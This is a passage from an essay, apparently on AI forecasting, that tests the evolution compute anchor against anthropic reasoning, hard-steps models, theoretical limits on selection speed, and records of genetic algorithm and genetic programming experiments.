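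The bacteria's earlier evolution did make a difference. No citrate users arose among 8.4 × 10^12 cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 × 10^12 cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations produced them significantly more often. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least one mutation that made citrate use easier to evolve had arisen by generation 20,000.

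They tested more than three times as many ancestral cells as the successful flask had produced in all its 31,000 generations, but the larger number did not make up for the missing history. This is a problem for any forecast that treats evolution as a fixed total of trials, because a total that is enough when trials build on one another may not be enough when they all start from the same place.

### What observers can infer from their own existence

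Suppose that only citrate-eating bacteria could become biologists. Each of them would find that citrate use had evolved in its own flask, whether this happened in one flask out of twelve or one out of twelve billion. Similarly, people would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet even if this happened on only one planet in 10^1000, as in Shulman and Bostrom's hard case.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from such a position. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

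Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so being in one of those rooms makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, other things equal, your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so it starts out a hundred times as likely as heads, and learning your room number then brings the odds back to even.

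Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the mere fact that human intelligence evolved is not evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, and useful evidence has to come from facts that weren't necessary for people to exist. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which observers don't need. If you thought it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers, finding it on Earth would make the 100% hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the 1% hypothesis.

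Under SIA, the existence of human intelligence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. If it evolves on most planets with life, there are about 10^1000 times as many observers like us as in the hard case, and SIA multiplies the odds by that factor. Someone whose other evidence put the odds at a trillion trillion to one against easy intelligence would still end up favouring it by 10^976 to one. SIA supports easy intelligence only up to a point, because if evolution were very quick, few planets would have civilisations that arose as late as ours, about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed.

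Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people may object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no data. SIA also implies that anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it. This is a good reason not to base a forecast on SIA alone. The biological evidence matters most to people who reject SIA.

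### Intelligence in separate lineages

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same trait, provides evidence that the selection effect doesn't undermine. Observers must have intelligent ancestors, but their existence doesn't require intelligence to evolve in other lineages, such as octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large central nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and hide food deceptively to protect it from thieves. Elephants, which split from our lineage about 100 million years ago, also use tools and may be comparable in intelligence to the non-human great apes.

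These cases count against the idea that getting from a simple nervous system to complex learning took extraordinary luck. But the luck could have come earlier, in what the animals inherited from their common ancestor, including neurons, which evolved only once. Eyes evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy, yet all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that the common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of the ancestral worm could likewise have made intelligence possible. Lineages can also share luck after they split, as birds and mammals did when an asteroid killed off the large dinosaurs.

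Even if crows evolved their intelligence easily, their brains may work in a way that can't develop much further. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to chess programs, which beat people at chess but are hard to adapt to anything else. No other species has reached human-level intelligence.

That last fact is weaker evidence of difficulty than it appears. Humans dominate the niche for technological animals, and no other human species survives. If the first such species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will find that they are the only one on their planet, however easily their intelligence evolved. Convergence therefore supports the argument from problem difficulty up to about the level of crows and elephants, but is little evidence about the step from there to human intelligence.

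### What the timing of evolution reveals

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the late arrival of intelligence on Earth that intelligence is rare. The time it usually takes to evolve could be anything from far shorter to far longer than a planet's habitable life. If it were far shorter, intelligence should have appeared much earlier in Earth's history. It would be a coincidence if the two times were similar, since one depends on biology and the other on the Sun. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve, and that it probably evolved unusually quickly on Earth by luck.

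Carter attributed the delay to a few hard steps, each with an expected waiting time longer than the planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson explained the consequences with a lock-picking example, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. If you hear only about the people who succeed, the three hardest locks each take them roughly 0.2 to 0.3 hours, and so would a lock that normally took a million years.

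The timing of hard steps in evolution can help show how many there were, but not how hard they were. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) gives the average date of step *m* out of *n*, on the rare planets that complete them all, as *m*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable lifetime. Four hard steps would on average fall at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of that lifetime.

Carter assumed that Earth would be habitable for about 10 billion years, which put humans near the halfway point and implied one or two hard steps. More recent estimates are closer to 5.7 billion years, which means humans arrived about 80% of the way through and fits four hard steps. Much larger numbers are unlikely. Among planets that complete *n* hard steps while habitable, the share that do so by the 80% point is 0.8^*n*, which is 21% for seven steps and about one in five billion for a hundred. Luck could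 therefore have got evolution past a few obstacles, but not sped up every stage of brain evolution.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (*Science Advances*), propose that there may have been no hard steps. The five most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells with nuclei, animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which is largely why people consider them improbable. But that could also be because the first species to evolve something took over the niche or changed the environment so that no others could follow, or because other lineages evolved it too and died out.

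Mills and colleagues give the example of photosynthesis in plants and algae, which began when an ancestral cell took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago. An amoeba acquired a different photosynthetic bacterium about 100 million years ago, but until biologists discovered this, the first event had long seemed unique. Only three species of this kind of amoeba are known, and if they had died out early, biologists would probably never have learned of the second event.

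Mills and colleagues point to oxygen to explain why humans came so late. People can't live long-term with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere reliably reached that level only about 400 million years ago, so the Earth was unsuitable for humans for the first 91% of its history. Carter had found it hard to imagine why intelligence should have been delayed, and low oxygen is a plausible reason. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

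Watson defended the hard-steps model but added delays to it. Photosynthesis took about half a billion years to oxygenate the air, and complex cells took over a billion more to transform the planet. If there are *n* hard steps, the delays total *D* and the habitable lifetime is *L*, the last step arrives on average at (*nL* + *D*)/(*n* + 1). With *D* at 1.5 billion years, the number of steps that best fits the timing of human emergence falls from four to between two and three. Watson thinks the most likely hard steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and the emergence of humans. Telescopes may eventually help settle the dispute. Watson expects almost no planets to show signs of oxygen-producing life, while the model without hard steps implies that such planets should be common.

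Much of this disagreement makes no difference to AI. An engineer doesn't have to invent photosynthesis or wait for breathable air, and Cotra's count starts only with the first nervous systems. The important question is whether any hard steps came after that. The oxygen explanation helps Mills and colleagues less here, because oxygen was plentiful for 400 million years before a technological species appeared. They reply in part that human abilities have precursors in many other animals, so humans may differ from them in degree.

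### Correcting the evolution anchor for luck

If evolution produces intelligence on only one of many planets, Cotra's 10^41 FLOP describes a single lucky run. Ege Erdil raised this problem in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. The simplest correction would be to divide the total by the chance of success, but if that chance were one in 10^1000, the upper bound would be too high to be useful.

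The correction could be much smaller, because lengthening a run raises the chance of success more than adding runs does. Ahuja and Schmidt credit this point to the AI researcher John Schulman. The citrate replays, in which trillions of ancestral cells were unsuccessful, also illustrate it. In the hard-steps model, the chance of completing *n* steps in a short time *T* is proportional to *T*^*n*. With five hard steps, a run ten times as long is 100,000 times as likely to succeed.

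Erdil took a success rate of about one in 10^20 planets from Hanson's model of how often expanding civilisations arise. Raising that rate to roughly even odds requires a run 10^(20/*n*) times as long, which increases the computation by the same factor.

| Hard steps | Orders of magnitude added | Corrected evolution anchor (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10 | 10^51 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 5 × 10^47 |
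| 6 | 3.3 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 2 | 10^43 |

Ahuja and Schmidt give Erdil's conclusion as a correction of up to six orders of magnitude, which roughly matches the table for three or more hard steps. They also cite Hanson's estimate of about six hard steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. Watson's two or three steps would require a larger correction, of about 7 to 10 orders of magnitude. The success rate is also very uncertain. Erdil noted that it could be arbitrarily low in an infinite universe, in which case no finite correction is sure to be large enough.

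He also suggested that the right correction might be zero. Hard steps should on average be hundreds of millions of years apart, but apes became humans within about 10 million years. If everything that matters for general intelligence developed in that time, none of it looks like a hard step.

The strength of this argument depends on when the wait for humans began. With four hard steps, the chance of a wait as short as 10 million years is under 1%, so a wait that began with apes would be strong evidence for Erdil's view. But Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. The chance of a wait of 500 million years or less is about 30%, which is unremarkable. Shulman and Bostrom likewise conclude only that there was at most one hard step since the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees.

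Even a single hard step would matter. A run ten times as long is only ten times as likely to achieve it, so the correction is as large as the step is improbable, and we can't tell from its timing how improbable it was. A correction of zero is reasonable for someone who thinks human intelligence is a modest extension of what apes already had, but six orders of magnitude is not the worst case.

Repeated experiments avoid the selection effect because researchers also record the runs that fail. One of Lenski's twelve populations evolved citrate use, which is compatible with a true chance of 0.2% to 38% per population over the same period. That range is wide, but researchers can't make a comparable calculation for intelligence on Earth because the number of failures is unknown. They can narrow such ranges by running more populations, most easily with digital organisms, which are programs that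 copy themselves and compete. But they could not feasibly run enough populations to observe an outcome that happens once in 10^20 attempts.

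## Mathematical limits on how fast selection can work

Mathematicians can calculate how long selection should take to solve a problem without running the experiment, as long as they specify how variation arises, which candidates survive and how fitness depends on the genome. Biologists call the relationship between genome and fitness a fitness landscape, and picture it as a map of every possible genome, with similar genomes close together and height showing fitness. Changing the landscape can change the calculated time from a microsecond to trillions of years, so a result proved for one landscape may be badly wrong for another.

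### Bits gained per generation

One measure of speed is how much information selection adds to a population's genes. The geneticist Motoo Kimura argued in 1961 that the maximum is one bit per generation, if a generation is the time a population takes to double. If half the population dies after each doubling, a variant can at most double its share. A variant carried by one individual in 1,024 therefore needs about ten generations to take over, and selecting one possibility out of 1,024 adds ten bits of information.

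In 1999, the physicist David MacKay got a very different answer for populations that reproduce sexually. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) describes and disputes his model. A genome has G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits, as in Mitchell's small genetic algorithm. Every generation the population doubles, and the less fit half dies. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. If parents also recombine their genomes, it gains on the order of √G bits per generation.

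If a genome of G = 10^8 bits starts out random, individuals have 50 million good bits on average, with a standard deviation of √G/2, or 5,000. Removing the worse half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 4,000 bits. Without recombination, selection soon uses up the initial variation, and further gains depend on new mutations. Recombination mixes the survivors' genes, so their children again differ by thousands of bits and selection can repeat the gain. Fixing the 50 million bad bits would take 50 million generations at one bit per generation, but around 20,000 with recombination, allowing for the fall in variation as good bits spread.

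*Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations* finds that this advantage depends on the population being finite. Recombination makes little difference in an infinite population, which already contains every combination. In a finite population, it adds variation as a higher mutation rate would, but without the extra harmful mutations.

Worden had published a much lower limit in 1995. If each pair of parents has N offspring, his limit is about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, with or without sex. That is one bit for four offspring and about ten bits for 2,000. He counts only information that affects observable traits. For example, a species with only blue eyes has one more bit than a species with an even mix of blue and brown. He accepts that his derivation is not rigorous. But he considers MacKay's assumption that fitness is additive absurd, because many chemical processes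 in a cell need a whole chain of enzymes. The enzymes' contributions therefore multiply, and one broken enzyme can reduce their combined contribution to zero.

MacKay's result still holds when fitness is a product of factors instead of a sum, as long as every factor is above zero. His model uses only the ranking of individuals, and ranking by a product is the same as ranking by the sum of the logarithms. The result fails when changes help only in combination.

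Worden's example depends on a similar assumption. He imagines a new sense organ that requires 40 bits, acquired in ten stages of four bits. Each stage raises fitness by 2% and takes about 130 generations to spread, so the organ takes about 1,300 generations, at 0.03 bits per generation. This assumes the stages happen one after another. If the ten changes were each useful on their own, a sexual population could spread them all at once, in little more than 130 generations. Lenski's bacteria can't do this because they don't have sex. MacKay's rate is probably more realistic for small adjustments to a working body, and Worden's for a new organ whose parts depend on one another.

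Worden applies his limit to the brain. He estimates that animals have gone through about 100 million generations since brains appeared, and that brain design gained perhaps a tenth of a bit in each, for a total of at most 10 million bits. The human brain grew rapidly in the last two million years, less than 1% of the time since brains appeared, so he concludes that people share about 99% of their brain design with other primates. This would support the view that human intelligence is a modest extension of what apes already had. But the extension could still have been hard to find, because selection can fail to find even 100 bits of design if partial solutions give no advantage.

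### Partial credit and the needle in a haystack

Computer scientists have studied the limits on the speed of selection most closely with a simple evolutionary algorithm, the (1+1) EA, which has one parent and one child. It starts with a random string of n bits. Each round, it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well.

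Suppose fitness is the number of correct bits. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) gives a short proof of how long the algorithm takes. The chance of correcting one particular wrong bit and changing nothing else is at least 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. With s wrong bits, the chance of an improvement is at least s/(en), so the average wait for one is at most en/s. Adding up the waits as s falls from n to 1 gives:

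en × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), or roughly en ln n

For n = 100, en ln n is about 1,250 evaluations. A more exact formula in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives about 1,070, a quarter of which go to fixing the last wrong bit. According to *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011), the time remains on the order of n ln n for any weighted sum of the bits, even if each bit is worth twice as much as the next.

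In the needle-in-a-haystack problem, only the full solution scores above zero. Since all other strings tie, the algorithm accepts every change and wanders at random until it finds the answer, which takes on the order of 2^n evaluations.

| Bits (n) | Every correct bit scores | Only the full solution scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 530 | 10^15 |
| 100 | 1,250 | 10^30 |
| 200 | 2,900 | 10^60 |

At a billion evaluations per second, the 100-bit problem takes about a microsecond with partial credit and 40 trillion years without it. The search without partial credit needs about 10^30 evaluations, which is the low end of Baum's range for the number of creatures that have ever lived.

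Many problems fall in between. If the 100 bits form ten blocks of ten, and each block adds to the score only when all its bits are correct, the algorithm needs tens of thousands of evaluations. The Royal Road experiments on genetic algorithms used fitness functions of this kind.

These running times also imply that recombination saves far fewer evaluations than generations in MacKay's model, which matters for anyone counting FLOP. On his additive landscape with 10^8 bits, the one-parent algorithm needs about 5 billion evaluations, one per generation. If a population of 10,000 is large enough not to lose good bits by chance, recombination finishes in about 20,000 generations of 20,000 children each, or 400 million evaluations. It cuts the generations by a factor of 250,000 but the evaluations only by a factor of 12. Sex therefore saves an enormous amount of time in nature, where a whole generation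 lives in parallel, but it saves much less computation because a computer has to score every child.

### Learning from a total score

Most useful traits are ways of responding correctly to many different circumstances, not fixed strings. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant built a model of how selection could produce such responses. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) defines the model using an ideal function, which gives the best response to every circumstance. An organism's genome represents a guess at that function. Its performance is the correlation between the guess and the ideal, which is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree half the time, and −1 if they never agree.

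Each generation, the organism produces a limited number of mutants, and each mutant's performance is estimated from a limited sample of circumstances. If any mutants beat the parent by at least a set margin, one of them becomes the next parent, and mutants that occur more often are more likely to be picked. Otherwise, the next parent is picked from those that perform about as well as the current one. A class of functions is evolvable if selection can get close to any ideal function in the class from any starting point, with high probability. The numbers of generations, mutants and samples may grow only polynomially (like n² or n³, rather than 2^n) with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

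Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class of functions is evolvable exactly when a program can learn it efficiently from correlations alone. Such a program can propose a function and receive an estimate of how well it correlates with the right answers, but has no access to individual examples. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) proves that the equivalence still holds if the ideal function slowly changes.

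Some useful classes of rules pass this test. *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (Yu and Zhou, 2009) lists several that can evolve when circumstances occur with fixed frequencies, including rules that require several conditions at once, rules that require any one of several conditions, and rules that add up weighted evidence and respond when the total exceeds a threshold.

Parity functions can't evolve in Valiant's model. A parity function picks out some of its inputs and reports whether an odd number of them are on. Suppose there are 100 inputs, all combinations are equally likely, and the ideal function checks 50 of them. A candidate that checks 49 of the right inputs but misses the last one is right exactly half the time, because the missing input reverses the answer whenever it is on. A candidate that is wrong about 40 inputs also scores 50%, so selection can't favor one such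 candidate over another until one is exactly right. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013), a survey of Valiant's work, reports the more general result that no efficient method can learn parity from statistical summaries of this kind.

But a program that sees the individual examples can learn parity easily. Each example is an equation that typically rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough. The elimination method taught in school algebra then finds the answer in about a million steps. Selection can't solve the equations because an animal's number of offspring is a total score for its whole life, with no breakdown of which decisions were right.

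Recombination can greatly reduce the number of generations needed, but it doesn't remove this limit. Varun Kanade extended the model to sexual populations in 2011 and showed that they correspond to many processors querying correlations in parallel, so they still learn only from correlations.

The result is a weaker argument that engineers can outdo evolution than it first appears. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* notes that most learning algorithms can work, at least approximately, from statistical summaries. Parity is therefore hard to learn for most machine learning methods too, and the engineers' advantage comes from a special method for solving equations.

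Valiant's model also requires selection to produce the right responses directly, but selection can instead produce an animal that works them out. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* compares four theories of how animals come to act well. In three of them, evolution supplies well-adapted methods in advance, which makes thinking easy but the evolutionary problem intractable. In the fourth, thinking handles the hard problems, and evolution only has to select general problem-solving abilities. The evolutionary problem is then tractable in the model, though evolving such abilities could still be impossible for other reasons. A person can learn the elimination method even though selection never evolved a parity function, so evolved minds aren't bound by the limits on what selection finds directly.

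### Landscapes that take too long

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, asked how long an asexual population takes to evolve a gene with a new function. The target is broad, because any sequence close enough to an ideal one works. But in their basic model, mutations arise one at a time and all other sequences are equally fit, so the population drifts at random until it reaches the target.

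DNA has four letters, so a random sequence matches the ideal one at about a quarter of its positions. Suppose a population has drifted to a sequence that matches at half of them. The next mutation has a one-in-two chance of breaking a match but only a one-in-six chance of making one, because it must hit a wrong position and change it to the right one of three other letters. Drift therefore pulls the population back towards a quarter. If the function needs substantially more than a quarter of positions to match, the expected time to find it grows exponentially with the length of the gene, even from a starting point a few mutations away.

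More trials help little when a single search takes exponential time. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that even a polynomial number of independent searches from distant starting points would then almost certainly fail. Recombination speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the gene's length. Having many targets may not make the search fast either if they are scattered at random.

A steady supply of good starting points does help. If gene duplication keeps producing sequences a fixed number of mutations from the target, a polynomial number of attempts is enough to reach it. For a gene of 1,000 letters that needs two particular changes, the chance that the next two mutations are the right ones is about one in 4.5 million. Most attempts drift away from the target, but new ones keep starting until one succeeds. Chatterjee and colleagues call this repeated supply of starting points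 a regeneration process.

The biologist Claus Wilke objected that this is a tautology, since it says that evolution succeeds on landscapes where it can succeed. In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), he points out that models can produce any search time, from logarithmic on a smooth landscape with one peak to exponential on a flat one. Which model resembles nature is an empirical question. He cites Lenski's citrate-eating bacteria and an estimate that 18 protein-coding genes have arisen from non-coding DNA in the human lineage since it split from the chimpanzee lineage.

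Wilke is right that the theorems don't show that evolution is slow in nature. They are more useful for judging artificial evolution. Living things have had working genes to copy and modify for billions of years, but an evolutionary algorithm that starts from random strings has none. If it has to cross a flat region of the fitness landscape, a better starting point helps much more than extra processors, as the citrate replays also suggested.

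Selection can also be slow when the fitness landscape isn't flat. Kaznatcheev's *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* showed that a population can't always quickly reach a local peak, a genome that no single mutation improves. Biologists have traditionally assumed that it can, even if a higher peak lies elsewhere. Kaznatcheev calls a landscape easy if a population can reach a local peak in a moderate number of steps, and hard if it would take infeasibly long.

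Selection can be slow to reach the peak even in a landscape that has only one peak and an uphill path to it from everywhere. Selection follows whatever improvement is available, which may lead it along an unnecessarily long path. In one such landscape with six genes, a population that always adopts the fittest available mutation takes 14 steps to reach a peak two mutations away. In the version with 120 genes, it takes about 2 × 10^18 steps, which at one per second is longer than the age of the universe. That result assumes each mutation spreads before the next arises. For more rugged landscapes, Kaznatcheev argues that no evolutionary process can find a local peak quickly, even one that sometimes accepts harmful mutations. This stronger claim relies on a conjecture in complexity theory that is widely believed but unproved.

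A population that never reaches a peak can keep improving, so Kaznatcheev sees hard landscapes as a possible explanation for open-ended evolution. He shows that on hard landscapes the advantage of the best nearby mutations can't shrink exponentially fast and must follow a power law, as in long-term experiments with bacteria. The match is suggestive, but Wiser and colleagues derived their power law without assuming a hard landscape. Kaznatcheev proves that hard landscapes exist but doesn't show how common they are.

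### The no-free-lunch theorem

Under the no-free-lunch theorem, all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible fitness landscape. Suppose a program has scored 99 different strings and has to choose an untested one to score next. Across all the landscapes that fit those 99 scores, each untested string is good equally often, so no rule for choosing can do better on average than picking at random.

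William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, used the theorem to argue that evolution is no more efficient than blind chance. Wilke gives the standard reply that evolution takes place on biological landscapes, which tend to be fairly smooth, rather than on all possible landscapes. Nearly all possible landscapes are lists of random scores. For 100-bit strings with only two possible scores, writing down a typical landscape would take about 10^30 bits. Biological landscapes come from physics and chemistry, where a small change often has a small effect.

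We therefore can't learn much from the theorem about how fast evolution is. But it does mean that forecasters can't assume an algorithm that worked on one landscape will work as well on another without first checking whether the landscapes are alike.

### How far a computation budget goes

What selection can find with a given amount of computation depends on the fitness landscape. If scoring a string takes one operation per bit, Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is enough for the one-parent algorithm to solve a string of about 3 × 10^19 bits when each correct bit raises the score. When only the full solution scores, the same computation is enough for about 129 bits, and a thousand times more would raise this to 139.

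How solutions are encoded affects the speed of selection as much as the problem does. If a program gave every possible 100-bit string its own random 100-bit code and mutated the codes, each solution would keep its score. But similar codes would no longer give similar solutions, so a search that took about 1,250 evaluations would take on the order of 10^30. In nature, the encoding itself evolved. One participant at the Santa Fe workshop that Millhouse and colleagues describe suggested, based on work with artificial neural networks, that redundant parts might make it easier for selection to find improvements.

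Real evolution also violates most of the assumptions behind these results. Genomes change length, and rivals, partners and parasites evolve too, so the fitness landscape keeps changing. Selection has no preset target and can favor any change that helps an organism reproduce. Some functions may be so common that they turn up by chance. Chatterjee and colleagues mention an experiment in which Bartel and Szostak found a new ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction, in a pool of random sequences, but they doubt that this could work for long sequences.

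Exponential growth in search time also matters little while a problem is small. Finding the one correct 20-bit string, with no partial credit for near misses, takes about a million evaluations. A computer can do that many in a fraction of a second, and one of Lenski's flasks produces hundreds of times that many cells in a day. Selection can therefore cross a gap with no partial credit if the gap is short enough. A forecast that treats evolution as a recipe depends on whether an engineer can find an encoding and an environment in which every gap on the way to intelligence is that short.

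## Genetic algorithms and genetic programming with a set goal

An engineer who sets the goal can also choose the encoding and the test, and can try to leave selection no long gaps to cross. Researchers have done this for goals as different as a string of ones and a spacecraft antenna. Their records show how much selection added and how much people had to work out beforehand.

### A landscape built for genetic algorithms

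John Holland thought genetic algorithms work by assembling building blocks. Selection spreads short stretches of string that raise fitness, and crossover joins them into longer stretches that raise fitness further. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest tested this idea with a fitness function designed to suit it, called a Royal Road function. Each string has 64 bits in eight blocks of eight. A block adds 8 points to the score if all its bits are ones, and nothing otherwise.

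They expected the genetic algorithm to find the all-ones string quickly. They expected hill climbers, which change a single string one bit at a time, to do badly, because seven correct bits in a block score no better than none. They ran each method 200 times.

| Method | Average evaluations to find the all-ones string |
|---|---|
| Hill climber that accepts ties | 6,179 |
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
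| Two hill climbers that accept only improvements | Never found within 256,000 |

The fastest method flips a random bit and keeps the change unless the score falls. Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that the other two hill climbers keep a change only if the score rises. If no block is one bit short of completion, no single flip can raise the score, so they start again from a new random string. Accepting ties lets the fastest method keep changing the string until it happens to complete a block.

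Its average running time can also be calculated. A string with only one block would take about 301 evaluations. With eight blocks, each completed block leaves fewer useful places to mutate, so the expected total is 301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or 6,549 evaluations.

The genetic algorithm was slow at least partly because of hitchhiking. A string that completes a block scores well and leaves many offspring, so its zeros spread too, especially those close to the completed block, because crossover rarely separates them from it. The search for the remaining blocks then starts from many near-copies of one string instead of many different strings.

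Mitchell and colleagues calculated how fast a genetic algorithm could be without this problem. Their idealised version draws a new random string each time and adds any completed block to a saved string. It would need about 700 evaluations, roughly a ninth as many as the best hill climber. But it only works if the programmer knows in advance which blocks to save, which means already knowing the solution.

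The real genetic algorithm did better with a different fitness function, a 128-bit version that gave a smaller reward for each advance. It reached the second and third of four levels much faster than the hill climber, and reached the third about twice as often. Neither method reached the fourth level within a million evaluations.

Populations and crossover therefore don't guarantee speed. On a landscape that experts had designed for genetic algorithms, using a genetic algorithm multiplied the number of evaluations needed by ten. This is a problem for Shulman and Bostrom's hardware claim, since how much a given number of evaluations achieves can vary greatly with how the algorithm uses them.

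### Successful designs and what people supplied

In March 2006, NASA launched three small satellites to measure the effects of solar activity on the Earth's magnetosphere. Linden, Hornby and colleagues had evolved an antenna for the satellites. It had to fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. Each candidate was a short program for building an antenna out of wire, with instructions to add a segment of a given length or turn by a given angle. Evolving programs in this way is called genetic programming.

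A simulator calculated how each antenna would transmit and receive. The fitness function multiplied three penalties. In the final version, these were for a poor electrical match with the radio, a weak signal at the required angles, and uneven coverage. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the team initially used two evolutionary algorithms with different encodings and fitness functions, and built the best antenna from each.

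People had already narrowed the search considerably. Linden and colleagues chose the type of antenna from experience, and at first required four identical arms. Then the mission's orbit changed, and the antenna also had to work straight overhead, where a design with that symmetry has no signal. More selection could not have fixed this, because every candidate had the same symmetry. The team switched to a single arm, ruled out branches because they were hard to build precisely, and revised the fitness function. The team had a new antenna in less than a month.

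A contractor had also designed an antenna by conventional methods. On a mock-up of the satellite, two conventional antennas achieved 38% efficiency, one conventional and one evolved antenna together achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, and the conventional one about five months. Lohn, Hornby and Linden submitted the evolved antenna to a website for evolved results that compete with human work, and these figures support the claim that it does.

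Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* how Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip with reconfigurable connections, without using a simulator. He selected for circuits that could distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, he had a circuit that did this perfectly, but it worked only at the temperature of the lab and depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled components that had no connection to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse, apparently because they had been affecting it electromagnetically. With a real chip, nobody had to compute the physics, but selection could use accidental features of the chip and the room.

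Genetic programming can also start from code that people have written. The GenProg system repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them and scoring each candidate by how many tests it passes. Miikkulainen and Forrest (2021), in *A biological perspective on evolutionary computation*, cite a study in which GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each.

| | Antenna | Circuit | Program repair |
|---|---|---|---|
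| Encoding | Instructions for adding and turning wire | Connections on a chip | Program code |
| Test | Electromagnetic simulator | The chip itself | Running the program |
| Score | Three penalties multiplied together | How well the circuit separated two signals | Number of tests passed |
| Starting parts | A 0.4 cm feed wire | A manufactured chip | An existing program with a bug |

In all three cases, selection worked on a narrow problem with a test that was easy to run, and it produced something useful that nobody had designed in detail. Linden and colleagues expect evolutionary design to be useful wherever engineers have simulators that are fast, accurate and capable enough. Such simulators are much easier to get for a piece of wire than for a mind that has to learn and act in a world.

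### Runs of up to a million generations

Most engineers stop a run once they have a good enough solution. Lenski's experiment with bacteria inspired William Langdon, a computer scientist at University College London, to continue his runs for much longer. Most of his programs are trees of operations. The leaves are inputs and constants, each branching point combines the values below it, and the root gives the output. Crossover replaces a branch of one tree with a branch from another.

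Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, ran some populations for 100,000 generations on a logic problem. They usually found a best possible answer quickly and kept it for thousands of generations. During some periods of tens or even hundreds of generations, every program in the population behaved identically.

Once a program solves a logic problem perfectly, it can't improve any further. Langdon and Banzhaf therefore switched to a problem in which programs can keep getting slightly closer to the target, in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (2019). The programs had to match the curve x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points. In most runs with 4,000 programs, the average error fell below 0.0001, typically after more than a thousand smaller and smaller improvements. Fitness was usually still improving near the end of a run,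 but more slowly than at the start, as in Lenski's bacteria. Some runs with only 48 programs reached a million generations.

The programs also grew, and the largest had almost 400 million instructions, although a person can write the formula for this curve with nine arithmetic operations. Seven of the eleven longest runs ended because the computer ran out of memory. In the populations of 4,000, program size grew roughly in proportion to the number of generations raised to a power between 1.1 and 1.9. At that rate, a run ten times as long needs about 130 to 800 times as many operations if the computer evaluates every program in full. Most of the computation therefore goes into the late part of the run, where the improvements are smallest.

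Later experiments also found continued improvement. Langdon and Banzhaf (2022), in *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming*, evolved tree-shaped programs with more than two billion instructions, but found that the depth of the trees limited further progress. Langdon (2025), in *Open-Ended Evolution with Linear Genetic Programming*, instead evolved lists of instructions to match a chaotic series of numbers. Runs of up to 100,000 generations typically still produced hundreds of improvements in the later stages. These results show that fitness need not stop rising, but a closer match to the same numbers is not a new ability of the kind Lenski's bacteria gained when they began to feed on citrate.

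### Why changes deep in a program have no effect

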